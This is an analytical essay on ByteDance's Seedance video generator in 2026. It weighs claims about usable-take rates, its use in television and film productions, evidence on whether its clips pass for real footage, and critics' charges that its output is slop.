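The strongest claim about Seedance as a production tool was that 90% of its first attempts were usable. If true, this would matter more to a producer than any one beautiful clip, because discarded takes waste money and especially time.

The claim goes back at least to 9 February. Wallstreetcn's *What does Seedance 2.0 mean for AI applications?* (2026), an article about a brokerage's note to investors, put the industry's average usable rate at under 20% and Seedance's at over 90%. It attributes the second figure to "media reports" that quote several practitioners, but it doesn't name the reports or the practitioners, say how many clips were counted, or define "usable". An AI-written summary above the article omits the practitioners and attributes the figure to the brokerage.

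Wallstreetcn used the figure to estimate the cost of a 90-minute film. Generating 90 minutes of video once would cost 1,800 yuan. If 80% of the results were useless, the film would cost nearly 10,000 yuan, but with Seedance's success rate it would cost only about 2,000. The estimate assumes a price of about a third of a yuan per second. In April ByteDance charged three times that, so the film would cost 6,000 yuan even if nine takes in ten worked.

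A 90% success rate is also less comfortable than it sounds. Take a scene of twelve shots, which at 15 seconds each would last three minutes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all twelve succeed first time is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

So about 72% of such scenes would need at least one retake, but the producer would need only 13 or 14 attempts on average, compared with 60 at a success rate of 20%. In practice the failures wouldn't be independent. A simple close-up might work every time while a crowd shot fails repeatedly, and the crowd shot would then hold up the scene.

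A report ByteDance published later offers only limited confirmation. For text-to-video, it gives "usability rates" of 84% to 98% across the qualities tested, but it scores each quality separately and counts 3 out of 5 as usable. A clip can therefore pass on motion but fail on following the prompt. The rates for the three measures of the picture were 98% for motion, 85% for following the prompt and 96% for aesthetics. If the failures were independent, about 80% of clips would pass on all three, and in any case the share can't be higher than 85%.

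The pass mark matters even more. Raising it to 4, which seems closer to what a paying client would expect, lowers the three rates to 67%, 51% and 62%. Only about 21% of clips would then pass on all three measures if the failures were independent, and at most 51% could pass if they were not.

People who work with these tools seem to expect several takes. In September ByteDance added a mode that makes cheap 480p drafts before the user pays for a 1080p version. To show how much it saves, the company worked out the cost of a five-second clip that takes four attempts, according to DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, a November column on Seedance in film and television. A company whose model nearly always succeeded first time would have had little reason to build a draft mode, although the four attempts were only an illustration and directors often want a choice of takes even when the first is fine. In AI film-making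 more generally, Kévin Mendiboure spent 242 hours and used 3,229 generations to make a short called *Catacombs*, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026).

The 90% figure is therefore plausible if "usable" means free of obvious faults, but it is almost certainly too high as an estimate of how often the model gives a director the shot they wanted.

### What productions did with Seedance in 2026

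The best evidence that the tool could be used in a production came from Chinese television. DoNews reports that Seedance generated 918 shots for the romantic drama 早春晴朗 (roughly "Clear Early Spring"), which filled 46 minutes of the finished series. The column is close to an advertisement for ByteDance, and everyone it quotes is happy with the product, but its figures are unusually specific.

They average three seconds a shot. Seedance mostly supplied parts of scenes that the crew had otherwise filmed, such as views through car windows, buildings in the background and a sea of clouds. For a campfire on a beach, the crew lit the actors as if a fire were burning and added generated flames afterwards. Lu Beike, who directed the visuals of the science-fiction series *Three-Body*, said that an ordinary television budget would have forced the makers to cut a more ambitious scene, a mudslide. They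 tried it with Seedance 2.0, prepared a conventional version in case it failed, and used the AI version.

Another series, 小城良方 ("Small-Town Remedy"), needed a seal lying on a bed. Quan Hongkun, the head of the effects company, said a computer-generated animal normally takes about six months and more than ten steps, which is too much for most television dramas. With Seedance 2.5, the team needed two or three steps and finished at least ten times faster, though they still had to design the seal and study how real animals move. That saving is large, but much smaller than the one an unnamed film worker claimed in Wallstreetcn's February article, which was that an effects shot had become thousands of times cheaper and tens of thousands of times faster. The February estimate seems to have compared a month's salary with the price of generating one clip.

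The Hollywood director Jon Erwin was about to deliver the historical film *Young Washington* when Seedance 2.0 came out. He reopened the film and spent the last two weeks remaking many of its effects, DoNews reports. For a river scene, the crew dug a pit in Ireland for the actors, and Seedance added the water and the surroundings. One version of a shot took about eight minutes, whereas effects artists can spend months on water. Ruairi Robinson had predicted something close to this after posting the Cruise and Pitt clip. The film opened in July and stayed high in the North American box-office chart for several weeks, though that was due more to its subject and marketing than to the river effects.

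The German director Tom Tykwer, who made *Run Lola Run*, used Seedance 2.5 for an experimental single-take film of 10 to 12 minutes. His team filmed fewer than ten actors in a real school, and the model turned them into several hundred students and added an erupting volcano. Tykwer insisted on real performances because he thinks audiences respond most to the unplanned moments between people. Curious Refuge had similarly found Seedance 2.0's characters "super robotic" when they spoke.

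All four productions filmed real actors and used Seedance for what was too expensive, slow or dangerous to film. The footage was part of a real production pipeline, which made Blom's phrase true more literally than he probably intended. But the productions still used crews, and the model had improved since February. A 4K version of Seedance 2.5 became available to 20 selected studios and directors on 22 October and to other customers on 16 November.

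Fully generated features are a harder test. The most detailed figures are for *Flames of Dachen*, a 120-minute film about young volunteers who settled a Chinese island in 1956. A core team of five made it with Seedance 2.0 in 48 days for less than 500,000 yuan, or about $69,000, according to China Daily's *Five-person crew completes AI feature in 48 days* (2026). That is at most $575 a minute, well below the cost of Kwok's micro-drama. But the team produced only half a minute of film per person per day, compared with two minutes at Tang's rate. The chief producer, Wang Zhengduo, named three main difficulties, two of which hardly arise in a 15-second clip: recreating the historical settings, keeping the look consistent over a whole feature, and compliance.

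The film had 1.45 million views in its first three days on three big streaming sites. This shows that people were curious, but not how many watched for two hours. The praise that China Daily quotes came from a seminar about the film, where one speaker, a member of a national political advisory body, called it a "milestone".

*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute feature that the AI video company Higgsfield made with Seedance 2.0, premiered in Cannes on 21 May. Science and Technology Daily took it as a sign that AI was ready for the industrial production of high-quality features. One screening is weak evidence for that, particularly as Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Москве состоялся показ фильма из Канн, полностью созданного нейросетью* (2026) places it at the Marché du Film, the market where companies sell films to distributors. A screening there doesn't mean that the festival selected the film. Patton (2026),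 in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How*, reports that Higgsfield publishes the film's prompts as part of a free course in AI film-making, which makes *Hell Grind* easier to check than Robinson's fight.

In July, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, called Seedance 2.5 "the movie industry's favorite video generator". The item underneath gives no evidence for this claim and describes an update for people who make product visuals, social media advertisements and portfolio pieces.

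The February forecasts seem least accurate about cost. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) suggested that Seedance 2.0 could produce "million-dollar cinematic scenes in minutes, for tens of dollars". That may be a fair price for generating one scene, but all of these productions also involved other work. AI features that aimed for cinemas or a more polished look cost far more than *Flames of Dachen*. According to Chen (2026), in *China’s first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday*, *Sanxingdui*, the first fully AI-generated feature with a permit for Chinese cinemas, took more than two years to make and cost over 10 million yuan, and its makers generated 1.2 million preliminary images.

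The animated feature 疍家风云, released online on 5 December, combined Kling with conventional computer graphics. It took more than 100 people 19 months, and its chief director, Li Wei, told the Beijing News that it was more tiring than making a traditional film. For a fight on a boat, the team generated many clips and picked out moments that seemed to fit together. Sometimes they didn't fit in the edit, and the team had to go back to the storyboard. Co-director Zhang Yumeng couldn't estimate how much money AI had saved, because the team had never had the chance to make a comparable film without it.

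## The claim that Chinese tools closed the uncanny valley

In February, the American business magazine Fast Company argued in *China's new AI video tools close the uncanny valley for good* that Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 were the first AI models to generate video "truly indistinguishable from film". This was a much bigger claim than Blom's later one that Seedance 2.0's footage looked professional.

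### Fast Company's argument

Fast Company based its case on a contrast with Darren Aronofsky, the American director of *Black Swan* and *The Whale*. Around the end of January, *Time* magazine and Aronofsky's AI studio, Primordial Soup, had released the first episodes of *On This Day... 1776*. According to Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026), the year-long series of short videos retells the American Revolution 250 years on, with photorealistic versions of George Washington, Thomas Paine and Benjamin Franklin. Ben Bitonti, president of Time Studios, presented it as an example of "thoughtful, creative, artist-led use of AI".

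The series used human voices and Google's video generator. It drew millions of views, but commentators called it "a horror" and mocked its stiff faces and the way things changed shape on screen. Fast Company agreed about these faults, explaining that people easily notice when something is wrong with a face, refuse to accept it as real and are automatically repelled.

The magazine argued that the two Chinese models had solved this problem because people and objects in their clips stayed coherent over time. It also called Seedance 2.0 a director's tool because reference inputs gave users more control over the result.

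The contrast has some basis. In ByteDance's own text-to-video tests, evaluators rated the movement in clips about emotion and facial expression higher for the Chinese models Seedance 2.0 (4.00 out of 5) and Kling 3.0 (3.64) than for Google's Veo 3.1 (3.00).

But Aronofsky's team was making a historical series, so it had to make particular people deliver particular lines, episode after episode. Seedance users could post whatever came out best, and many of them chose fights, in which viewers don't look at a face for long. A fair comparison would give both models the same scene from *1776*, and Fast Company didn't base its case on one. People who watched the Seedance clips also usually knew that AI had made them, so they couldn't tell whether the clips would otherwise have fooled them.

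Other publications made similar claims. RADII promised "no more creepy Uncanny Valley vibes", and nss magazine credited Seedance with overcoming the slight changes of shape that had made earlier AI video eerie. The news digest Briefly was more careful, saying in its summary of the Fast Company article that the two models had "narrowed" the gap.

### What Mori meant by the valley

In 1970, Japanese robotics professor Masahiro Mori described the uncanny valley in a short essay in the journal *Energy*. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Brajeshwar translates the essay's Japanese title, *Bukimi no Tani*, as "The Valley of Eeriness".

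Mori imagined a graph of how much warmth people feel toward things as they become more humanlike. Warmth rises at first, as with a stuffed bear or a friendly-looking robot, then drops steeply for things that are almost human, such as a wax figure. It recovers only when people can't tell the difference between the likeness and a real human. Mori also thought that movement made the rises and the drop steeper, which is one reason the idea is so often applied to video.

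On Mori's graph, a figure leaves the uncanny valley by becoming indistinguishable from a person. Fast Company could therefore treat eliminating viewers' unease and perfectly imitating film as the same achievement.

However, the graph illustrated an idea, not measurements. In Discover's *The Creepy Feeling in the Uncanny Valley*, Karl MacDorman, who translated the essay into English, calls the uncanny valley a rule of thumb rather than a hypothesis or theory. He showed the magazine's writer several unsettling robots that don't look close to human, including one less humanlike than R2-D2, the dustbin-shaped robot in *Star Wars*. If a crude machine can be creepy, the absence of creepiness doesn't prove that a likeness is perfect.

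"Closed the uncanny valley" could mean that viewers no longer feel uneasy, that they can't tell a clip from film, or that they prefer these clips to other models' clips. One of these can easily be true without the others. For example, most cartoons aren't eerie, though nobody mistakes them for film. Viewers can also prefer a clip to every other AI clip and still think it looks fake.

### Whether viewers still felt uneasy

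A TechRadar reviewer watched a large number of Seedance 2.0 videos in late February and called them "a nightmare dreamscape". In Gwinn's comedy, all 12 members of a band were copies of the same musician, and many of the restaurant's customers looked oddly alike. The reviewer found it almost enchanting but still felt that something was off.

The reviewer had more complaints about *Time Traveler*, a five-and-a-half-minute film that Hashem Al-Ghaili made in a day for under $200. Nobody in it blinks. Emotions are missing or come out as strange tics, and one character seems to sniff his pen in panic. Across Seedance videos, the reviewer noticed plasticky skin, stilted dialogue, and bodies that sometimes moved as if they had no bones.

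Some of these faults may not have been Seedance's. Gwinn's starting picture came from Google's image model Nano Banana, which could have introduced some of the duplicate musicians. The missing blinks are harder to excuse. An adult typically blinks about 15 times a minute, or three or four times in a 15-second clip. Few viewers would notice missing blinks in a fight with several cuts, but over five minutes of conversation their absence becomes very strange. This helps explain how Fast Company and TechRadar could reach such different verdicts on the model in the same month.

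TechRadar expected these problems to disappear within a few months. In the spring, Runway, an American company that makes a competing video generator, announced in *Crossing the Uncanny Valley of AI Media* that AI video had crossed the valley. Runway had shown three AI-generated short films and an advertisement to producers, actors, studio staff and others, and reported that everyone thought the films "worked". But it didn't report how many people watched or give any scores, and it asked about story and emotional involvement rather than eeriness. It also conceded that the valley had not disappeared and that "we are beginning to move through it".

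Runway's best evidence is the advertisement for an invented watch brand. The company says the advertisement got more than 100 million views on Instagram within 48 hours of its release on 13 April, many of them through accounts that didn't mention AI. It probably would not have done so well if the faces had repelled people. But it was short, and view counts don't measure how viewers felt.

Unease is easy enough to measure directly. For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate candidate videos for eeriness on a seven-point scale while preparing a larger experiment. Their AI clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. No comparable ratings seem to exist for Seedance 2.0, so the claim that it removed the unease rests on the impressions of a few writers, who disagreed.

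Unease can also come from a close likeness, which is almost the opposite of Mori's problem. Pan Tianhong was disturbed by a Seedance clip because it sounded so much like him. McCombs School of Business' *Climbing Out of the Uncanny Valley* predicts that people will increasingly react to AI material that seems too polished, or to doubts about whether it is authentic. If so, better faces alone won't remove the unease.

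### ByteDance's evaluation

ByteDance designed its own test, SeedVideoBench 2.0, with help from experts in the media industry. Software measured the more objective qualities, such as the stability of movement. For subjective ones, such as beauty and storytelling, the company brought in people from advertising and game production, who rated clips without knowing which model had made them. *Seedance 2.0* gives these average scores out of 5 for text-to-video:

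| Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 |
| Picture follows the prompt | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Sound matches picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Sound follows the prompt | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 |

Seedance came first in every row, usually by a wide margin. Its scores were good, but only about 10% of its clips got the top score of 5 for motion, and 9% for aesthetics. The scale doesn't define a 5 as looking like real film, but if Seedance's clips were indistinguishable from film, more than one in ten should presumably have scored 5 for motion.

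The scores also fit poorly with Fast Company's pairing of Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0. Experts scored Kling 0.65 points below Seedance on motion, closer to Sora and Veo than to Seedance. If both models imitated film perfectly, experts should have had trouble telling their motion apart.

However, ByteDance chose the prompts and categories, and some of the detailed results are based on very few clips. The published percentages for Seedance's pictures are consistent with a total of 326 clips across 30 categories, or about 11 in each. The blind rating makes favouritism less likely, but it can't correct for prompts that happen to suit Seedance.

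Besides the faults it had already admitted in bodies, lips and sound, ByteDance mentioned fine visual noise, which makes small details shimmer. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* adds that the company listed "hyper-realism" among the model's limitations, which is odd for a model whose output was supposedly indistinguishable from film.

The company also ran the test that Fast Company's claim called for. Evaluators tried to tell Seedance 2.0's clips from real ones, and ByteDance used what it learned to adjust the look of the model's output. It published no figures from this test. Accuracy near 50%, no better than guessing, would have been good advertising, which is a reason to suspect that the evaluators did better than that, though the company may have considered the test internal.

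### What an Elo rating can show

The best independent evidence that people preferred Seedance came from two public voting sites, Arena and Artificial Analysis. A voter sees two clips from unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns many such votes into an Elo rating, a system first used to rank chess players. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the predicted share of votes for A is

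P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In spring 2026, Seedance 2.0 led one of Artificial Analysis's four video categories, image-to-video with sound, with 1,182 points. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 was second with 1,168 and led the other three categories. SkyReels V4 was third with 1,091. Based on these scores, Seedance would be expected to win about 52% of head-to-head votes against HappyHorse and about 63% against SkyReels.

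Seedance's lead on Arena was clearer at first. On 8 April it had 1,450 points for text-to-video, with a margin of error of 15, against 1,371 for the best version of Veo 3.1. A gap that size means Seedance would be expected to win about 61% of votes between the two. Seedance had beaten a 1080p version of Veo with 720p video, which ByteDance took as a sign that viewers care more about movement and coherence than about resolution. HappyHorse then joined Arena too and came within 16 points of Seedance.

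An Elo rating only describes how a model does against other models. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted win rates unchanged, so no particular score shows that a model's videos look real. A vote between two ModelScope clips of Will Smith eating spaghetti in March 2023 would also have produced a winner, even though neither clip looked real.

Voters are also asked about more than realism, so they may choose the clip that follows the prompt better, has nicer colours or is more exciting. Dull real footage could easily lose to a spectacular generated clip.

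Adding real footage to the comparisons and asking viewers which clip looks more realistic would solve both problems. *SynthForensics* (2026), a research project on AI-generated videos of people, included such a comparison. Viewers chose the project's clips as more realistic 76.5% of the time against clips from older collections of fakes, but only 23.8% of the time against real footage, although they could also call the two equal. The project appeared in the month of Seedance 2.0's launch, so it almost certainly didn't include that model, but its results show that beating other fakes is weak evidence that a clip can pass for real.

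### Blind tests against real footage

Several groups have asked people to tell real clips from generated ones. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim's *Synthetic Realities* (2025) compared three ways of making AI video. Runway's *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026, tested the company's own model. Xue and colleagues used everyday scenes in a November 2025 experiment with American adults. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies.

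| Study | People | Correct answers | AI models | Seedance 2.0 tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 60% | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | No |
| Runway | 1,043 | 57.1% | Runway Gen-4.5 | No |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 62.5% | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | No |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | 71.9% on real clips, 60.3% on generated ones | Nine generators, including Kling | Yes |

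In the first three studies, half the clips were real, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People did only slightly better.

Liang and colleagues provide the only result for Seedance 2.0. They had each model continue from the first frame of a real video, then asked trained student reviewers whether the result was real, generated or uncertain. In 4,566 judgments of Seedance clips, reviewers answered "real" 51.9% of the time and "generated" 40.7% of the time. Seedance did best of any generator in the study, and Kling came second, with 47.7% of judgments calling its clips real. The two models Fast Company picked were therefore unusually hard to identify as generated.

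But reviewers called the genuine videos real 71.9% of the time, 20 percentage points above the figure for Seedance clips. If the two kinds of video had been indistinguishable, the figures should have been about the same. The reviewers could tell the difference, but not very well. In an even mix of real and Seedance clips, they would have been right about 56% of the time, counting "uncertain" as a mistake.

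Of 1,522 Seedance clips, 249 fooled all three reviewers assigned to them, and 159 of those, about one in ten of the total, also fooled two more reviewers. Someone who picks the best of many attempts, as people on social media do, could therefore post a clip that almost nobody would question, even though the model's typical clip is less convincing.

The set-up probably helped the models. They started from a real first frame, with real faces and a real place, whereas a text-to-video model has to generate everything. Disaster footage is also often shaky and blurred, so viewers forgive faults that would look wrong in a film. But the reviewers were trained and could look at a sheet of 16 still frames. Someone scrolling through X has neither advantage and usually isn't looking for fakes.

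The older studies cast doubt on Fast Company's words "for the first time". Sarfraz and colleagues presented their results in December 2025, two months before Seedance 2.0 appeared. Their viewers mistook text-to-video clips from Google's Veo 3 for real footage more often than not, identifying them as AI only 43% of the time. Fast Company's example of what AI video got wrong was a series made with Google's technology. The figure rests on only six clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts at each. Still, by this standard, a good short clip could already pass for real before the Chinese models arrived.

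Viewers in the same study spotted clips made from a still picture 79% of the time. Those clips came from a different model, LTX Video, so the result doesn't show that starting from a picture makes a clip less convincing. In a separate category for scenes in the style of film and television, viewers spotted the Veo clips 55% of the time. That is closer to what "indistinguishable from film" means, but the figure is based on just two clips.

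In Runway's study, viewers were best at spotting fakes when the videos showed people, the subject Mori wrote about in describing the uncanny valley. They were right 58% to 65% of the time about faces, hands and human actions, but only 45% to 47% of the time about animals and architecture.

Runway's headline finding, that over 90% of people couldn't reliably tell its videos from real ones, is less impressive than it sounds, because people had to judge at least 15 of 20 five-second clips correctly to count as reliable. Someone who judges 70% of clips correctly on average would still fail that test 58% of the time. The average accuracy of 57.1% is a better guide to how well people could tell the difference.

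None of these experiments compared a Seedance scene with a similar scene from a film. Xue and Sarfraz and their colleagues also removed the sound, which would have hidden any stilted dialogue. The experiments support a narrower claim, that many people can't reliably identify a short, well-made AI clip. That is still a remarkable change from 2023. But even though Liang's reviewers were judging short clips rather than a film, they could still tell Seedance clips from real footage at a rate better than chance.

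### The claim at the end of 2026

Chinese tools did not keep their lead. On 5 November, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both of Arena's video lists, according to DoNews. In the ranking for 9 to 15 November, the Chinese technology site IT Home reported Seedance 2.0 in sixth place for video, its successor Seedance 2.5 in seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 in eighth. IT Home notes that differences within the margin of error count as ties.

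A separate Chinese test, SuperCLUE, covered clips made from a still picture. MiniMax H3 led its October results with 71.46 points, according to the Chinese site Kuai Keji. Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63 and shared third place among Chinese models with Kling V3 Pro. Seedance lost points because its restrictions, such as those on real people, blocked some tasks, which the testers scored as zero.

Competitors have since matched what made Seedance unusual in February, so a magazine making Fast Company's argument today could cite more models. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) describes generated sound as something buyers now expect and clips of 15 to 30 seconds as standard.

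It would still be hard to say that the tools had closed the uncanny valley "for good". When DoNews published a comparison of Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0 in mid-November, it began with complaints from people who use such tools every day. A lead character's face changes from one shot to the next. Chinese shop signs turn into gibberish. Fights are still among the easiest scenes to recognise as AI, because the blows can look limp and weightless. More than three years after the AI video of Will Smith eating spaghetti, the way noodles twirl when a character picks them up with chopsticks still looks fake at a glance.

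## Jia Zhangke's short film and the criticism that the clips were slop

In February, several critics accepted that Seedance 2.0 made better-looking video than its rivals but still called the results slop. A short film by Jia Zhangke, one of China's most respected directors, was the hardest to dismiss that way.

### Jia's conversation with himself

*Jia Zhangke's Dance* came out for the Chinese New Year and was on X by 16 February, four days after the model's official launch. In it, Jia talks with a man who looks exactly like him. They argue about whether films made with AI are dressed-up copies of human work or a new kind of art, and one of them turns out to be an AI copy of the other. The pair then travel through a series of settings, which reminded The Verge's reviewer, Charles Pulliam-Moore, of *The Matrix* (*Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope*, 2026).

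Dao Insights' *Doubao and Jia Zhangke test AI filmmaking with Seedance 2.0 short film* describes the two men revisiting famous scenes from Jia's films and re-creating moments from them. At the end, the AI Jia suggests going to see the new era, and the real Jia replies, "This is my work."

Dao Insights takes that line to mean that the human director is still the author. But according to TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked*, both men in the film are AI-generated, so the "real" director who claims the work is as artificial as his copy. Jia probably intended the joke. He said he hoped the film would make people laugh and then think about the essence of creation, and added, "As for the answer, like AI, I'm still learning."

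Dao Insights describes the film as a joint project with Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and suggests the company wanted to show that Seedance was for serious film-makers as well as people making memes. TechRadar says only that Jia produced it. Neither reports whether ByteDance commissioned the film or paid him, and it isn't clear how much of the prompting and editing he did himself. TechNode reported that in 2024 Jia was one of nine directors who joined a campaign by Kuaishou, a ByteDance competitor, to make three-minute films with Kling.

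Jia has been consistently friendly to the technology. Before making the short, he said that to shoot a film "you may only need one director", according to The Asia Business Daily's *ByteDance launches AI model that generates movie-quality videos*. In February he wrote that he wasn't worried about AI replacing film, because the camera had once been an unsettling invention too. In May he spoke at a ByteDance cloud division event in Cannes. Huanqiu quotes him as calling AI the latest invention in an art that technology had created, and comparing it to writers' move from pen and paper to computers. Science and Technology Daily reported that he also hoped to make a film with Seedance 2.0 about worlds the eye can't see.

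The comparison with a writer's computer is too generous, because typing a novel instead of writing it by hand doesn't add characters or scenes, whereas Seedance supplies faces, gestures and cuts that nobody requested. The American director Steven Soderbergh, who used AI in a documentary about John Lennon, made a better comparison when he likened AI to the drum machine, which performs. "We still have drummers," he said. Bleasdale replied in *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie* that Soderbergh should try being a session drummer in the 1980s, when the machines arrived.

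### What The Verge and No Film School objected to

In a review published on 24 February, Pulliam-Moore first praised Ruairi Robinson's clips, saying that the digital Tom Cruise looked a lot like the real one and that the characters' movement could almost pass for choreography. Pulliam-Moore thought Seedance videos looked far better than much of what people had made with Sora, Veo and Runway, but still called the model "just another slop generator".

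One reason was that the model had become famous for polished copies of other people's work. Pulliam-Moore also suspected that it could re-create real faces so accurately because ByteDance had trained it on material the company had no right to use.

The other reason was how AI video is made. A human crew can make something sloppy, but Pulliam-Moore calls AI footage slop because it comes from "workflows devoid of any direct authorial or artistic intent". A model can't always follow a story or a character's motives, and its output seems to tell a story because the footage it was trained on did.

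Jia's film doesn't fit this definition well. Pulliam-Moore found it smoother and more coherent than anything one would easily find on the Sora app, even though people in the background sometimes vanished. He gives Jia's skill much of the credit, since the film joins very short shots so that they seem to belong to longer takes. Planning a film around a tool's weaknesses shows the kind of intent that slop is supposed to lack.

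Pulliam-Moore's remedy doesn't fit the definition either. He suggests that AI video might stop being slop if it looked better and its makers proved they didn't need to steal, as Adobe and the studio Asteria are trying to do with licensed training data. Licensing would address the complaint about theft, but a user could still type two lines into a fully licensed model and post whatever came out.

*Seedance 2.0 Brings Phenomenal AI Video and a Ton of Red Flags*, published by the film-making site No Film School on 11 February, described the model as already better than Kling, Veo and Sora. Its "red flags" were mainly about where ByteDance got its training data and how closely the clips resembled existing characters. A later article, *Seedance 2.0 Videos Continue to Break the Internet*, focused more on artistic merit. It said that few AI videos, if any, had inspired the writer as their favourite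 films did, and doubted that users would make anything more meaningful than they could with a camera, a script and some friends.

These critics called the clips "slop" for different reasons, complaining that the clips borrowed their stars, told no story, involved too little human choice, or appeared in overwhelming numbers.

### Borrowed characters and stars

The TechRadar article treats borrowing as a problem, but argues that the clips of Cruise and Pitt fighting, Kanye West singing in Mandarin and Spider-Man swinging through the air would have been slop even if their makers had borrowed nothing.

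Films that don't rely on borrowing are the best reply to the complaint about it. Jia used his own face and scenes from his own films. On 21 July, the *District 9* director Neill Blomkamp released *Nightborne*, a 13-minute science-fiction film that adapts a novel by Peter Watts and bases its characters' faces and voices on human actors. Zhong (2026) reports in *Neill Blomkamp发布AI生成科幻短片Nightborne* that Seedance 2.0 generated every shot, but still saw a clear gap between the film and conventional effects or live action, especially in facial expressions and physics. Blomkamp called the film a test and hopes to make a feature the same way.

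A smaller example is Chloe vs History, an Instagram account about a time-travelling influencer. Coast FM's *Could this uncannily good AI make blockbuster films that are worth watching?* (2026) describes it as a new balance between entertainment and education.

Early users chose to generate Tom Cruise instead of inventing someone, so much of the blame is theirs. But ByteDance let them do it, and the model sometimes copied without being prompted to. When the podcaster from *AI For Humans* asked for *Friends* characters in *Game of Thrones*, he also got Neil Patrick Harris. The objection to the training data applies to everything the model makes, even films like Jia's and Blomkamp's.

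### Fights without a story

The writer and director Zack Morrison called a Spider-Man clip "a screensaver" because it had no story, TechRadar reports. The article's own writer compared the viral clips to early cinema, when people watched films of a train pulling into a station because moving pictures were new. The 15-second limit only partly excuses the lack of a story, since plenty of advertisements tell one in that time.

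Longer films gave Seedance users more room for a story, but the results were mixed. Critics reviewed *Hell Grind*, the 95-minute feature that Higgsfield showed in Cannes in May, as a film rather than a demonstration. It follows a group of thieves trying to rescue a friend from the underworld. In *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026), JoBlo's editor found it tedious and worse than even the weakest films made by people, with fights that had little weight or creativity and dialogue that was unintentionally funny.

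*The AI Movie 'Hell Grind' Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026) was kinder, calling the film visually impressive and the plot passable. The sadness felt real to the reviewer when the hero looked at a photo of the woman he had lost and remembered their childhood in an orphanage, but then the characters began to laugh in eerie unison with their eyes wide open. Tubefilter's *At Cannes, ByteDance brings generative AI films into the market* described the artistic reception as "middling". Bleasdale was much harsher, but he was judging from the trailer.

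People, not AI, seem to be responsible for most of the script's faults. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, said that AI wrote only a few short filler moments, which he thought were noticeably weaker than the rest. But JoBlo's editor suspected that the film-makers, who are from Kazakhstan, had used AI for some of the dialogue or for translation.

A video tool's limits can also damage a film at the script stage, as the Chinese feature *Sanxingdui* shows. Its makers worked with the company behind Vidu, a Seedance competitor, and had the same difficulty keeping a character's face consistent. In *不变的面孔、简化的文明* ("Unchanging faces, simplified civilisation", 2026), the entertainment outlet Jingxiang Yule argues that the team avoided changing hair, make-up or clothes for this reason. So the heroine spends decades in ancient China in the same spacesuit without ageing, because in the story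 astronauts have had an operation to prevent it. The script also avoids scenes that need two actors to respond closely to each other.

Kong (2026) makes a related argument in *上映3日仅收获百万票房，首部AI院线电影为何遇冷？* about why the same film skips journeys. The characters decide to go to a snowy mountain and are there after a single cut. Kong blames the models' limit of 8 to 30 seconds per generation, because small errors in clothes, props and light accumulate from one shot to the next. Conventional films skip journeys too, so this can't be the whole explanation, but these errors do limit the stories a writer can choose from.

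So the lack of story in a 15-second fight was the user's choice. In a feature, the tool deserves some of the blame.

### How much the maker chose

Robinson said he had typed two lines and pressed a button, which gave critics their best evidence that AI films involve little human choice. Whether or not that was the whole truth, he seemed proud of how little he had done.

Makers of longer films say they do much more. According to the publicity in The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, the first 25 minutes of that film took 16,181 generations to produce 253 finished shots, or about 64 per shot, with prompts typically around 3,000 words long. Jiang Defu, a producer of *Sanxingdui*, rejected the idea that his film was "generated with one click". He told Zhang (2026), in *China's first AI-made feature film seeks to offer audiences something original*,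 that the team had made five major overhauls and close to 100 smaller changes.

These numbers show that people worked hard and made many choices. Selecting shots is a large part of any editor's job and is widely regarded as artistic work. But the many rejected attempts also suggest that the directors often couldn't get what they asked for.

Another reply is that AI could give one artist more control. *Hell Grind*'s director predicts in Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* that filmmaking won't need a crew. If he is right, one person could make the choices that a studio now divides among hundreds of people, or could leave most of them to the model.

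The most convincing answer is to keep filming actors. SEEN, a studio co-founded by the French director Luc Besson, plans to make an animated film called *The Furious Five* by filming actors and using Seedance 2.0 to turn their performances into animation. The actors would then decide details such as the timing of a glance. SEEN's chief executive, Guillaume Lacroix, told the audience in Cannes that this would need no motion-capture stage or green screen.

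Seedance makes it very easy to leave almost everything to the model, which is a fair criticism of a tool that ByteDance sells to artists, but nobody has to use it that way. A Coast FM reporter who looked at how people were using it concluded that AI wasn't very good at making watchable video on its own.

### Too much to watch

Making a good film doesn't answer the complaint that there are too many AI videos. In *首部AI院线长片遇冷，给我们上了一课* ("The first AI feature in cinemas flopped and taught us a lesson", 2026), Zhejiang Xuanchuan, a commentary account run by the province's propaganda department, reports that 430,000 micro-dramas came out in China in the first eight months of 2026, and that AI generated more than 90% of them. That is nearly 1,600 new AI serials a day, made with many different models. Users of Higgsfield alone generate about six million items a day, according to the company.

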